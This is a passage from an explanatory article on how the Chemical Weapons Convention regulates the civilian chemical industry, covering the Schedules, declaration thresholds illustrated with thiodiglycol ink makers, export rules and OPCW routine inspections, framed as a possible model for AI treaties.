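# How the Chemical Weapons Convention accommodated the civilian chemical industry, and whether its design could work for AI

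## The treaty, the industry and the chemicals they share

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they own. It came into force in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty from The Hague, has 193 member states. Many of the chemicals used to make the weapons are also used to make plastics, medicines, pesticides and paint, so the Convention allows this civilian trade and the OPCW sends inspectors into the factories. Several proposals for treaties on artificial intelligence (AI), which also has both civilian and military uses, borrow from this design. How much of it would work for AI depends on what made it work for chemicals.

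### The 1925 ban on use

A chemical weapon harms people through a substance's toxic effects on the body, whereas an ordinary shell relies on blast and fragments. Germany introduced chlorine gas to the battlefield in 1915, and over the next three years the two sides used 17 toxic agents in all, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study the US Congress commissioned from its Office of Technology Assessment. These included phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and sulfur mustard, which damages the skin, eyes and lungs.

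Governments answered with the Geneva Protocol, which they signed on 17 June 1925 and which is still in force. It forbids the use of poison gas and bacteriological methods in war, but not their development, production or storage. Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that it is also a contract. The parties "agree to be bound as between themselves", so a party attacked with gas may reply with gas, and the promise does not extend to states outside the Protocol, or to colonies and insurgents. Many governments stated this right to retaliate in a reservation when they joined, though most have since withdrawn it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) notes that the Protocol also has no means of verification, and describes the result as a no-first-use agreement.

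A country that reserves the right to retaliate with chemical weapons has a reason to stockpile them. Germany developed and stockpiled nerve agents such as tabun and sarin before and during the Second World War, the Allies stockpiled their own chemical weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept accumulating them through the Cold War. None of this production broke the Protocol. *Chemical Weapons*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), estimates that some 25 states were developing a chemical weapons capability in the 1970s and 1980s. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s.

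The diplomats of the 1920s had considered restricting production several times, but gave up because the chemicals were dual-use, meaning that they had civilian as well as weapons uses. In 1922 a subcommittee of the Washington Naval Conference, a meeting of the main naval powers, concluded that the growing peacetime use of several war gases made it impossible to restrict the manufacture of any of them. A few delegates thought that laws might cap the quantities, but most thought even that was unworkable.

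The Americans tried again in 1925, when they went to a conference in Geneva on the arms trade and proposed banning the export of war gases. The head of their delegation, Theodore Burton, conceded that somebody would have to find the dividing line between gases for war and gases for legitimate industry. Zanders records that the delegates had no good tools for drawing it. They also worried that an export ban would leave countries without a chemical industry defenceless, while producing countries could still supply themselves. Delegates agreed almost unanimously that a trade ban was worth little unless everyone first renounced the use of gas, so they wrote a separate protocol on use. The gap in the Geneva Protocol therefore came in good part from the dual-use problem, which the delegates left unsolved.

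### The talks in Geneva

Chemical weapons went onto the agenda of the disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1968 but did not get their own working group until March 1980, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC timeline*. The negotiations took 12 years (UNODA's count), two decades or about 25 years (the figure in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 1994 report *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention*), depending on the starting date used.

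Talks between the two superpowers produced some of the treaty's main parts. NACWC's *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by the Indian government office that deals with the treaty, credits a US–Soviet working group with early discussion of a permanent secretariat, two kinds of inspection and controls on precursors (the chemicals used to make toxic agents). Negotiations picked up after the United States presented a draft treaty in 1984, and again at the end of the decade. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* attributes the second acceleration to the gas attacks of the Iran–Iraq War. The Office of Technology Assessment adds the waning of the Cold War and the fear of Iraqi chemical attack during the 1991 Gulf War, which persuaded negotiators that they had limited time to finish.

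Negotiators agreed on the text on 3 September 1992. The treaty opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 countries signed it that month. It could take effect only after 65 countries had ratified it. Most observers expected this by early 1995, but the treaty did not take effect until 29 April 1997.

The Convention closes the gaps in the 1925 Geneva Protocol. It bans production and possession as well as use. Each State Party (a country that has joined the treaty) undertakes "never under any circumstances" to do what the treaty forbids. This removes the right to retaliate with chemical weapons, and with it the excuse for keeping a reserve stock. Countries with stockpiles had ten years to destroy them, with a possible extension of five. The same rules apply to every State Party, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets different rules for states with nuclear weapons and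 states without them.

### Weapons from ordinary plants

Destroying the old stockpiles was expensive, but it was clear what had to be destroyed. Preventing a country from secretly making new chemical weapons was harder. Nuclear weapons require a large, specialised and costly industrial base, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment found that a country can make chemical agents with generally available commercial equipment, and that nearly all of the ingredients also have legitimate uses. As early as 1924, experts advising the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, warned that a hostile neighbour with a big chemical industry could do its research in secret, produce the results in bulk at any of its chemical works and attack without notice.

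Earlier arms control mostly counted deployed weapons and hardly touched private business. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was a rare exception, and it let Soviet inspectors into only two privately run plants in the United States. The chemical industry had tens of thousands of sites worldwide. In 1993 the United States had roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants, with about a third of the world's production capacity and at least 25 plants in every state. American manufacturers shipped $292.3 billion worth of chemicals in 1991 and employed 846,400 people. In Japan, a preliminary survey by the trade ministry suggested that 2,000 to 3,000 plants, around half of the country's chemical factories, would have to file yearly reports under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but only about 100 would be liable to inspection.

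Outside the chemical industry, makers of cars, electronics, paper and photographic materials buy and process some of the same substances, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected a number of them to have duties under the treaty as well.

These figures from the early 1990s describe the industry as it was when the treaty was negotiated. NACWC's *Status of Participation* now puts the share of the world's chemical industry located in member states at about 98%. This high share makes the treaty fairer, because a firm that accepts reporting and inspection has few competitors in countries that have not joined.

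No government was going to close such an industry, or even one branch of it, for the sake of disarmament, so the negotiators needed a rule that would ban the weapons but still let industry use the chemicals.

### A ban by purpose

Their rule is the general-purpose criterion, which Zanders traces to the technical committees that took up the League's unanswered questions after 1925. It defines a chemical weapon by the chemical's intended use. Under Article II of the Convention, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities held must also fit the permitted purpose.

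The terms are broad. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, however and wherever somebody made it. A precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing one. Munitions specifically designed to release such chemicals count as chemical weapons too, even if they are empty, and so does equipment specifically designed for use with those munitions. Against this stands a short list of permitted purposes:

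- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful activities;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, for instance the testing of gas masks;
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

Phosgene shows how the rule works. It was used as a weapon in the First World War, and manufacturers now produce it in very large volumes, much of it for making plastics. A company that makes phosgene to produce plastics is within the law, but if it fills artillery shells with the same phosgene, it is making chemical weapons.

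The condition about types and quantities covers cases in which nobody admits to a forbidden purpose. If the plastics company held many times more phosgene than its plant could use, the company and its government would have to explain the excess, even if the stated purpose was peaceful. The type of chemical can also point to a forbidden purpose. A stock of several tonnes of sarin would be suspect because no commercial product needs it.

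The general-purpose criterion makes prohibition the default. *What is a chemical weapon?*, on Zanders's website The Trench, emphasises that a toxic chemical is illegal unless it falls under a permitted purpose. The criterion also does not go out of date, because it applies even to poisons that nobody has yet synthesised. A treaty that banned only named substances would invite chemists to invent new ones.

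The drawback is that purposes are hard to see. An inspector can sample a tank and establish that it contains phosgene, but the sample can't show what the owner means to do with it. The inspector can, however, compare facts that ought to agree if the owner is honest: how much the plant made, how much it used or sold, and whether its equipment suits the product it is supposed to be making. That requires figures from the plant in advance. Somebody must also decide which plants and chemicals are worth checking, because Article II covers far too many toxic chemicals to track them all.

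The Convention has an annex with three lists of chemicals, called the Schedules, which determine what states must report and what inspectors visit. The lists are used only for verification and do not limit the ban. Chlorine is on none of them, but anyone who releases it to kill people has used a chemical weapon. The checks therefore cover much less than the ban does, and a government that wanted to cheat would presumably start with activities that are banned but not checked.

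The negotiators of 1925 had settled for a prohibition alone. Their successors also needed inspections, because governments would not give up their own weapons on trust and reconnaissance satellites reveal little about what a chemical plant is producing. George Bush, then the US vice president, told the Geneva conference in 1984 that no sensible government signs a treaty unless it can ascertain that it is getting what it contracted for. Some analysts thought certain signatories would probably try to cheat anyway. Others worried that a rogue company might make chemical agents for a foreign customer without its own government knowing. The Office of Technology Assessment expected inspections to make cheating harder and give the other parties some warning, but not to prevent every violation.

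### From the firm to The Hague

The Convention binds only governments, so each State Party has to pass domestic laws that require firms to report and to admit inspectors, and that make it a crime for any person or corporation to do what the treaty forbids to states. Each State Party must also set up a government office, called a National Authority, to deal with the OPCW. India's is the NACWC.

Each firm works out how much of each relevant chemical it has produced or, for some chemicals, processed and consumed, and reports the figures to its government. The National Authority combines the reports into a declaration, the state's official account of the relevant chemicals and plants on its territory, and sends it to the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff that includes the inspectors. When the Secretariat decides to visit a plant, the National Authority makes sure the visit takes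 place. The state, rather than the firm, answers to the other parties to the treaty for all relevant plants on its territory, including foreign-owned ones. In the early 1990s, foreign-owned companies accounted for roughly a third of chemical production in the United States.

A chain like this fails if the firms at the bottom do not know they are part of it. In February and March 1993, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency held seminars in five cities to tell businesses about their coming duties. It invited 2,400 companies that dealt in chemicals named in the treaty, and 110 took part. Large manufacturers had followed the negotiations for years, but many small ones had never heard that the treaty would apply to them. The US government did not yet have a complete register of the plants it would soon be responsible for.

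OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes two kinds of inspection. A routine inspection is a cooperative visit to a declared site, made without any accusation, to check that the declaration is complete and accurate. A challenge inspection is made at the request of a State Party that suspects another of a violation. Inspectors can go to any place, declared or not, at very short notice, and the suspected state has no right to refuse.

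## Thiodiglycol and the three lists of controlled chemicals

Thiodiglycol is a sulfur-containing liquid that manufacturers use as a solvent in ballpoint ink and as an ingredient of water-based inks, textile dyes and some resins. It can also be converted in one step into sulfur mustard, a chemical weapon. In 1997 the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro warned clients that the Convention would affect even "unlikely" businesses such as ballpoint pen manufacturers, because certain ink solvents can serve as mustard precursors.

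The treaty bans mustard agent no matter who makes it or how. Whether an ink maker has to file reports and admit inspectors depends on which of the three Schedules thiodiglycol is on and how many tonnes of it the firm uses.

### Danger weighed against commercial use

The criteria for the lists, in OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, balance how dangerous a chemical is against how much of it industry needs. A Schedule 1 chemical poses a "high risk" to the purpose of the Convention, a Schedule 2 chemical a "significant risk" and a Schedule 3 chemical a "risk". Toxicity points to Schedule 1 if it *would* enable a chemical's use as a weapon, to Schedule 2 if it *could*, and to Schedule 3 if it *might*.

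Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little or no peaceful use that states have developed, produced, stockpiled or used as weapons. It also covers close chemical relatives of these agents and the precursors used in the last stage of their production. Sarin and sulfur mustard are on the list, as is saxitoxin, a natural poison. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains that laboratories use saxitoxin to calibrate their tests for paralytic shellfish poisoning. A State Party may make no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals a year and may never hold more than one tonne in total.

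Schedule 2 covers chemicals that are toxic enough to be weapons, or important in making them, but that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. *CWC Industry Outreach III* (Burck and Snyder, 1995), the record of a series of US government seminars for businesses, describes the schedule's two parts. Part A has three entries for particularly toxic chemicals: the amiton family of pesticides; PFIB, a by-product of fluoropolymer manufacture; and BZ, a military incapacitating agent that drug companies also use as an intermediate. Part B contains precursors, including thiodiglycol and DMMP, which is related to the precursors of certain nerve agents and is used as a flame retardant for textiles and foamed plastics.

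Schedule 3 covers chemicals that pose a risk but that industry may produce in large quantities. It includes phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and triethanolamine. Triethanolamine is a precursor of nitrogen mustard and an ingredient of shampoos, bubble baths and household cleaners.

Commercial use can keep a chemical off Schedule 1. Phosgene's use in war meets one of the criteria for that schedule, but it is on Schedule 3 because the plastics industry needs it. Thiodiglycol is so close to mustard that it resembles the last-stage precursors on Schedule 1, but too many businesses use it legitimately for it to be listed there. In January 1990 the negotiators still had not decided between Schedule 2 and Schedule 3, according to *Report from the Pugwash-SIPRI meeting on the TDG Project* (Lundin, 1990), an account of an expert study of the chemical.

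That decision mattered greatly to ink makers. A state's declaration covers plants that produce or use Schedule 2 chemicals, but for Schedule 3 chemicals it covers only plants that produce them. If thiodiglycol had been put on Schedule 3, a company that bought hundreds of tonnes of it to make ink would have had no site to declare.

The lists have few entries, but some cover whole families of compounds, including many that nobody has ever made. The *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) available from NACWC, India's National Authority, covers more than 2,000 individual chemicals. The parties first changed the lists in 2019, when they added new nerve agents to Schedule 1.

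### The thresholds

Listing a chemical creates duties only above a certain quantity. Part VII of the treaty's Verification Annex, which appears in full in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets the quantities for Schedule 2. A state must declare any site with a plant that produces, processes or consumes more than 1 kilogram of BZ, 100 kilograms of any other part A chemical, or 1 tonne of a part B chemical such as thiodiglycol. Routine inspection becomes possible at ten times those amounts.

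Producing a chemical means making it by a reaction. Processing it means handling it physically, such as by blending or purifying, without converting it into another chemical. Consuming it means converting it into another chemical. A company that blends thiodiglycol into ink processes it, and a company that reacts it to make a resin consumes it. Under decisions the parties have taken since 1997, OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) also counts chemicals that a plant makes and uses up within one continuous process without isolating them, and chemicals that a plant destroys as waste.

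The negotiators also wanted some information about plants that make no scheduled chemicals but have equipment that could make them. They therefore added a category called discrete organic chemicals, which includes nearly every carbon compound. The exceptions are the oxides and sulfides of carbon and metal carbonates, and NACWC also excludes pure hydrocarbons and explosives. A site that makes enough of these unlisted chemicals is an "other chemical production facility" and reports the range its total output falls in, without naming the chemicals. The threshold is lower for compounds that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because these elements occur in nerve agents and sulfur mustard.

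| Chemicals | Activity that counts | Declare above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) | Calendar years that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production | 100 g | Every declared facility | Previous or next |
| Schedule 2A: BZ | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg | Any of the previous three, or next |
| Schedule 2A: amiton, PFIB | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Any of the previous three, or next |
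| Schedule 2B, including thiodiglycol | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Any of the previous three, or next |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Previous or next |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Production by synthesis, whole site | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Previous |
| Unlisted, with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Production by synthesis, one chemical in one plant | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Previous |

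The 100-gram threshold for Schedule 1 chemicals applies to research, medical and pharmaceutical work. A state must declare any facility that makes these chemicals for protective purposes, whatever the amount.

NACWC's *Thresholds* gives the rule of thumb that the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold. This is exact for Schedule 2, where it creates a wide band of sites that the OPCW knows about but does not routinely inspect. The band is narrower for Schedule 3, and there is none for most unlisted organic chemicals, because any site large enough to be declared is also large enough to be inspected. The Schedule 2 thresholds have not changed since the negotiators wrote them, and the UK government (2025) still gives British companies the same three quantities.

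### Three ink makers

Suppose three companies in one country each run a single plant that blends nearly pure thiodiglycol into ink. The plants use 0.6, 4 and 12 tonnes of the chemical a year.

The company that uses 0.6 tonnes is below the one-tonne threshold, so its government does not have to declare the site. The government must declare the sites that use 4 and 12 tonnes, but the OPCW can carry out routine inspections only at the one that uses 12 tonnes.

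Both declarations include the name and address of the site, its owner, the building where the work takes place and the plant's main activities. For thiodiglycol, the company reports how much it processed, imported and exported during the year, and what sort of product it made. It also forecasts the coming year's quantity and when the work will happen, preferably to within three months. The state must send the past year's figures to The Hague within 90 days after the year ends, and the forecast at least 60 days before the new year begins. Companies must report to their own governments earlier, and Burck and Snyder told American firms to expect a deadline about 60 days before the international one.

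If the 4-tonne company then wins a large order and expects to use 11 tonnes, its government must tell the OPCW at least five days before the additional work begins, and the site becomes open to inspection.

The rule on years stops a company from leaving the system as soon as its business shrinks. Suppose the largest ink maker uses 12 tonnes in 2026 and 8 tonnes in every later year. Its site stays open to inspection through 2029, because 2026 is one of the three years before 2029. From 2030, the state still declares the site, but it is no longer subject to inspection. Likewise, the smallest company would need a declaration if it had used 1.5 tonnes two years ago or planned to use that much next year.

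The quantities refer to the chemical itself, excluding water and other ingredients. The OPCW's handbook gives the example of a site that consumes 12 tonnes of a 65% solution of another part B chemical and declares 7.80 tonnes. If our 12-tonne ink maker bought its thiodiglycol at that strength, it would also declare 7.80 tonnes and fall below the threshold for inspection.

Separately from the site declarations, the government has to report a national total for each Schedule 2 chemical. The one-tonne threshold for this report applies to the whole country, so the total should include the smallest company's 0.6 tonnes even though its site is not declared. The national total would be 16.6 tonnes, including 16 from the declared sites. But states decide how to collect this information, and a government that never surveys its small firms will miss the 0.6 tonnes.

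### Dilute mixtures

Many products contain small amounts of a listed chemical. If every shampoo factory and pen workshop had to report, the OPCW would receive a flood of declarations about substances that nobody could easily turn into a weapon. The Verification Annex therefore requires declarations for dilute mixtures only where the ease of recovering the chemical, together with its total weight, poses a risk. It left the concentration limits for the parties to settle later.

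In May 2000, member states settled on a concentration limit of 30% for chemicals in Schedule 3 and part B of Schedule 2. Under OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2 and 3* (2000), nobody has to declare a mixture that contains 30% or less of such a chemical. A pen factory that buys finished ink containing 20% thiodiglycol does not have to declare it, however many tonnes it uses.

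The ink maker that supplied that factory, by contrast, has processed a declarable chemical if it started with nearly pure thiodiglycol, because processing includes dilution. This is true even if the ink that leaves its plant is weak enough to be exempt.

The parties took much longer to agree on a limit for the more toxic chemicals in part A. In 2008 a conference reviewing the treaty noted "with concern" that they still had none. They adopted one in December 2009, twelve years after the treaty took effect, in OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A* (2009). Mixtures with 1% or less of a part A chemical are exempt. Those with more than 1% and up to 10% are exempt only if the yearly amount of the chemical stays below the threshold for inspection, which is 10 kilograms for BZ and 1 tonne for amiton or PFIB. Until the 2009 decision, a state could in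 effect apply its own limit, so companies doing the same work in two countries might have had different duties.

### Exports to countries outside the treaty

The Schedules also govern trade with countries that have not joined the treaty. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter by the OPCW officials Rautenbach and Kumar, describes the rules, which are again strictest for Schedule 1. From 29 April 1997, when the treaty took effect, a State Party could send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another State Party, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the shipment, and the recipient may not pass the chemicals on to a third country.

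The treaty gave industry three years to adjust to the rules for Schedule 2 chemicals. During that time, a company could still export thiodiglycol to a country outside the treaty if that country's government provided an end-use certificate, a signed statement of what the chemical is for and who will use it. On 29 April 2000 a complete ban replaced the certificates, and companies in member countries may now neither sell thiodiglycol to non-members nor buy it from them. The ban gave chemical firms a commercial reason to want their own governments to be members.

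Exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-member countries were never banned, but since 1997 the exporting state has had to obtain an end-use certificate from the importing country's government. In it, that government must list the types and quantities of the chemicals, their end uses, and the names and addresses of the end users. It must also promise that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes and will not be transferred to anyone else. If the buyer is a trading company, it has to identify the firms that will use the chemicals. The exporting state keeps the certificate and has no duty to send a copy to the OPCW. The certificate therefore protects against misuse only to the extent that the exporting government is willing to check the information in it.

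In May 2000, less than three weeks after the Schedule 2 ban began, the parties exempted from it consumer goods in retail packaging and products with a low concentration of a listed chemical. The limit is 10% for part B chemicals, stricter than the 30% limit for declarations. A company may therefore sell packaged ballpoint pens to a non-member country, but not a drum of ink that is 20% thiodiglycol, even though the same drum is too dilute to declare at home. Both limits are 30% for Schedule 3 chemicals.

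### The study of 1988 to 1991

While the diplomats were still negotiating, scientists used thiodiglycol to test whether rules of this kind could work. Pugwash, a forum in which scientists discuss disarmament, conceived the project at a 1988 conference in Dagomys, in the Soviet Union, and ran it with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The organisers chose thiodiglycol because it was a single step away from an agent that had just caused mass casualties in the Iran–Iraq War, it had clear peaceful uses, and its place on the lists was still undecided.

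Experts from East and West met in Geneva in January 1990. They included government advisers, academics, a vice-president of the chemical company Monsanto and a former DuPont manager. They drew a diagram of everywhere thiodiglycol went, from the producer through storage and distribution to the companies that used it, and looked for points where someone could divert it.

Lundin reports that they agreed on only one way to detect a diversion, a systematic materials balance. What a business had at the start of the year, plus what came in, should equal what went out plus what is left. If a distributor starts with 5 tonnes, receives 40 and ships 38, 7 tonnes should remain. If an inspector finds only 4, somebody has to explain the missing 3.

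Such a balance works only for a closed system, where everything that enters or leaves is recorded. The group thought it impractical to include end users, so the balance could cover only production through distribution. Anything after that would have to be checked another way.

The experts concluded that national totals alone would not reveal a diversion and that declarations under the draft treaty would have to cover distribution and storage. The Convention now requires states to declare individual Schedule 2 sites as well as national totals. It covers many of the end users whom the experts had thought impractical to include, but not the warehouses they had thought essential. A site that only imports or exports a Schedule 2 chemical needs no declaration, and the parties decided in May 1997 that repackaging and sub-distribution do not count as processing. A thiodiglycol producer has to say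 whether it sold to other industry or to a trader, but once the chemical reaches a domestic trader, it does not appear in declarations again until a large enough user declares it.

The group also left open the more basic question of whether it was necessary to prove that every tonne had gone to a lawful use, or whether inspectors could simply look for illegal mustard production, for example through challenge inspections. The treaty combines the two approaches. The stated aims of a Schedule 2 inspection include verifying that nobody has diverted the chemicals and that no Schedule 1 agent is present.

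SIPRI published the full study in 1991, with Lundin as series editor. Fourteen experts contributed, and the chapters include a global survey of thiodiglycol, a model for monitoring its production and distribution, an analysis of random sampling, and an account of a US trial inspection at a thiodiglycol facility. Trapp (2012), in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, credits the study with clarifying many technical issues in the verification of industry. Trapp sat on the steering group and so is not a neutral judge, but the 1990 report supports at least part of the claim. It identifies the information needed to check for diversion and the point in the supply chain where the check fails.

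### Below the thresholds

Burck and Snyder thought that the vast majority of American industry probably did not work with the chemicals on the Schedules. They estimated that up to 300 facilities did, of which about 10 would have to report on Schedule 1, 50 to 100 on Schedule 2 and 100 to 200 on Schedule 3. As many as 2,500 companies might have to report unlisted organic chemicals. Pillsbury Madison & Sutro put the number of firms concerned with Schedule 3 much higher, at about 1,000, apparently because it included companies that use the chemicals without making them.

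The exemptions help small businesses most. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the treaty to add only slightly to the paperwork of large manufacturers, which already kept detailed records, but to be a proportionately larger burden for small ones.

The same exemptions make cheating possible. Several small users under common control could together hold more thiodiglycol than a declared site without any of them appearing in a declaration. Even a single site might do so, because Burck and Snyder explain that the Schedule 2 thresholds apply to each plant separately. (For Schedule 3, production is added up across the whole site, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) guidance.) A company like our 4-tonne ink maker is declared to the OPCW, but no routine inspection will check its figures against its actual stock, and a dishonest distributor need not be declared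 at all.

Comparing national totals should catch some of this. If one country reports selling 20 tonnes to another that reports buying 15, the OPCW writes to both and urges them to find the reason. But its handbook describes such mismatches as a long-standing problem, and most of the causes it lists are innocent. Goods leave in December and arrive in January, countries apply different limits to mixtures, customs officers don't know the rules, and clerks confuse units. With so many innocent mismatches, a few diverted tonnes would be hard to notice.

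Site declarations also have gaps that involve no deception. Some Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites operate for several years before their governments identify them. When a site's output falls below the threshold, several states stop declaring it, and the OPCW then cannot tell whether the plant has reduced production or the state has forgotten to submit the declaration.

How serious this is depends on how much precursor the cheat needs. A government rebuilding an arsenal would need many tonnes, and so either a large undeclared plant or many small suppliers, any of which might expose it. A terrorist group needs far less, so thresholds in tonnes do little to stop it, and its own country's police would be a greater threat to it than the OPCW. The remaining safeguard against a government is the challenge inspection, which has no minimum tonnage, but another State Party must be suspicious enough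 to request one.

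## A routine inspection at a commercial chemical plant

The ink maker that blends 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year is open to routine inspection, so a team from The Hague will eventually visit it. The inspectors will check its declared quantities and look for signs of diversion or mustard gas production.

The procedure comes from the treaty's Verification Annex, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Suppose the ink factory is in Britain, where the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) tells firms what to expect at each stage.

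### Selection and notice

Every Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold receives an initial inspection, normally within a year of its first declaration. Inspectors use it to judge how much risk the site poses. They consider how toxic the chemicals and end products are, how much the site usually stores, how much it could produce, and how easily somebody could convert it to make toxic chemicals and fill weapons with them. An ink factory that only mixes liquids would presumably be hard to convert, but it keeps a mustard precursor in its warehouse.

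The Technical Secretariat then decides how often to return, based on this assessment and the findings of later visits. It selects sites with an algorithm that takes account of the declared data and the date of the last inspection. It must keep the exact timing unpredictable and may not carry out more than two of these inspections per site in a calendar year.

The OPCW must give the state at least 48 hours' notice before the team reaches the plant. The notice names the site, the inspectors, and the time and place of their arrival. The National Authority has one hour to acknowledge the notice, and in Britain the Authority telephones the company immediately.

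Two days' notice gives a company time to find its records and call in the right staff. A dishonest company could use that time to move some drums out of a warehouse, but it would also have to make three years of invoices, stock counts and production logs agree with one another.

### Up to four days on site

A team usually has two to four inspectors. They land at one of six designated British airports, where officials check their passports, written mandate and sealed bags of equipment. The government has 12 hours from their arrival to get them to the plant. Two civil servants and a technical adviser from Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, escort them.

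The visit begins with a briefing by the company, which may last up to three hours but usually takes only one. The inspectors know little about how the factory works at this point, because firms do not have to declare their manufacturing processes. The company gives them a site map and explains what it makes, where it uses thiodiglycol and how it arrived at its declared figures. The inspectors can then take a tour before they draw up a plan of the areas they want to see.

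Inspectors concentrate on the plant that handles the listed chemical. They may follow the material from the delivery area through the pipes and mixing vessels to storage and waste treatment. They also typically ask to see laboratories, control rooms, disused plants, fire stations and first-aid rooms. The British guide tells companies to expect questions about special air filters, toxic gas detectors and the medicines that first-aiders keep. Making a nerve agent requires precautions that an ink factory doesn't need, so the company would have to explain an unusual filter or a stock of antidotes.

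Under the Annex's general rules, reproduced on the US government's Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, inspectors can question any employee, with a government representative present. The representative can object to a question as irrelevant, but the inspectors may record any refusal in their report. They may not operate the plant's equipment, though they can ask staff to demonstrate it. If they want a photograph, someone from the site or the government takes it.

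Inspectors then check the paperwork, which for a Schedule 2 site means the declarations for the previous three calendar years and the records up to the day of the visit. They use purchase invoices, production logs, stock counts, delivery notes and waste records to calculate the kind of materials balance the Pugwash experts had recommended.

Chemical analysis provides a check that doesn't depend on the site's records, which can be false. Site staff take a sample while the inspectors watch, and the inspectors analyse it with their own instruments, on site where possible. They compare the results with an OPCW database that contained mass spectra for 4,711 chemicals at the end of 2024. If a sample has to leave the site, at least two OPCW-approved laboratories must analyse it, and the inspected state may keep a duplicate.

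Under the Annex, sampling is supposed to be a regular part of Schedule 2 inspections, but in practice it is rare. According to OPCW (2025), the organisation's report on its work in 2024, inspectors used it in 6 of that year's 200 industry inspections. They had used it in 11 inspections in 2015 and in none in 2021 or 2022. Even if all six cases in 2024 were at Schedule 2 sites, only one in seven Schedule 2 inspections that year included sampling. So when inspectors find that a site makes no mustard agent, they are usually relying on what they see and read.

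The inspection may last up to 96 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it. The inspectors are entitled to work around the clock but try to keep to the factory's normal hours.

### What the inspectors report

The team has another 24 hours to write its preliminary findings and go through them with the company and the government. The company can correct mistakes and point out sensitive information. A government representative countersigns the document only to acknowledge its contents. The inspectors then have ten days to prepare a final report, which stays confidential.

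The OPCW has three labels for problems:

- A recommendation to gather further information covers small errors in a declaration, such as an outdated company name or the wrong production range. The company usually corrects them in its next declaration.
- An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious. The ink maker would receive one if it had badly misstated its tonnage or left out a second listed chemical.
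- An "uncertainty" means that the inspectors could not confirm compliance, because records were missing or because the site denied them access they needed.

An uncertainty embarrasses the whole country because it casts doubt on the state's compliance with the treaty. The OPCW's Director-General asks the government for an explanation and, if that does not resolve it, must inform the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states that supervises the organisation's work. In Britain, a company that failed to keep adequate records or blocked access could also face prosecution.

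The 200 industry inspections in 2024 produced no uncertainties and 11 issues requiring further attention. In 108 of the inspections, inspectors recommended that future declarations include more information. Errors in declarations led to three inspections at sites that should not have been on the inspection list.

Inspections would produce these results if almost all declared plants were honest but often careless with their paperwork. They would also produce them if cheats kept their work away from declared plants, so a year without uncertainties is weak evidence that nobody is cheating.

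### Lighter rules for lower-risk plants

The four-day inspection applies only to Schedule 2 sites. Schedule 1 facilities face stricter rules. The OPCW can give as little as 24 hours' notice before its team enters the country, and the inspectors can stay for any length of time. In the copy of the Annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the rules for Schedule 3 plants are much lighter than those for Schedule 2. Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals have almost the same rules as Schedule 3 plants.

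| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice before arrival at the site | 48 hours | 120 hours |
| Maximum time on site, unless extended | 96 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum routine inspections per site per year | 2 | 2 |
| Choice of site | By assessed risk | Random, with weights |
| Access to records | Required, as appropriate | If both sides agree that it would help |
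| Sampling | Required by the Annex | Optional |
| Declarations checked in British practice | Previous three years | Previous year |
| Written agreement on procedure | Usual | Only if the state asks for one |

A Schedule 3 inspection also has a narrower purpose than a Schedule 2 inspection. It has to confirm that the site's activities match its declaration and that the site makes no Schedule 1 chemical, but checking for diversion is an explicit aim only of a Schedule 2 inspection. A company that makes phosgene declares its output only as a range, such as 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes. British companies are told to expect a materials balance for Schedule 3 chemicals too, but several missing tonnes of phosgene would not make such a declaration wrong.

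The Convention also limits how many of a country's Schedule 3 and unlisted plants the OPCW may inspect each year. The limit is three plus 5% of the number of such plants the country has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 20 such plants can receive up to four inspections a year, enough to cover one plant in five, while a country with 1,000 can receive up to 20, enough to cover one in fifty. The limit protects large chemical industries from too many inspections, but it also means that a plant may be much more likely to be inspected if its country has few of them.

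### Protecting trade secrets

A competitor could learn a lot from four days inside a chemical plant. The ink maker might want to hide the proportions in its recipe, its customers' names or an unusual piece of machinery. None of these has anything to do with chemical weapons, and the treaty gives companies several ways to protect them.

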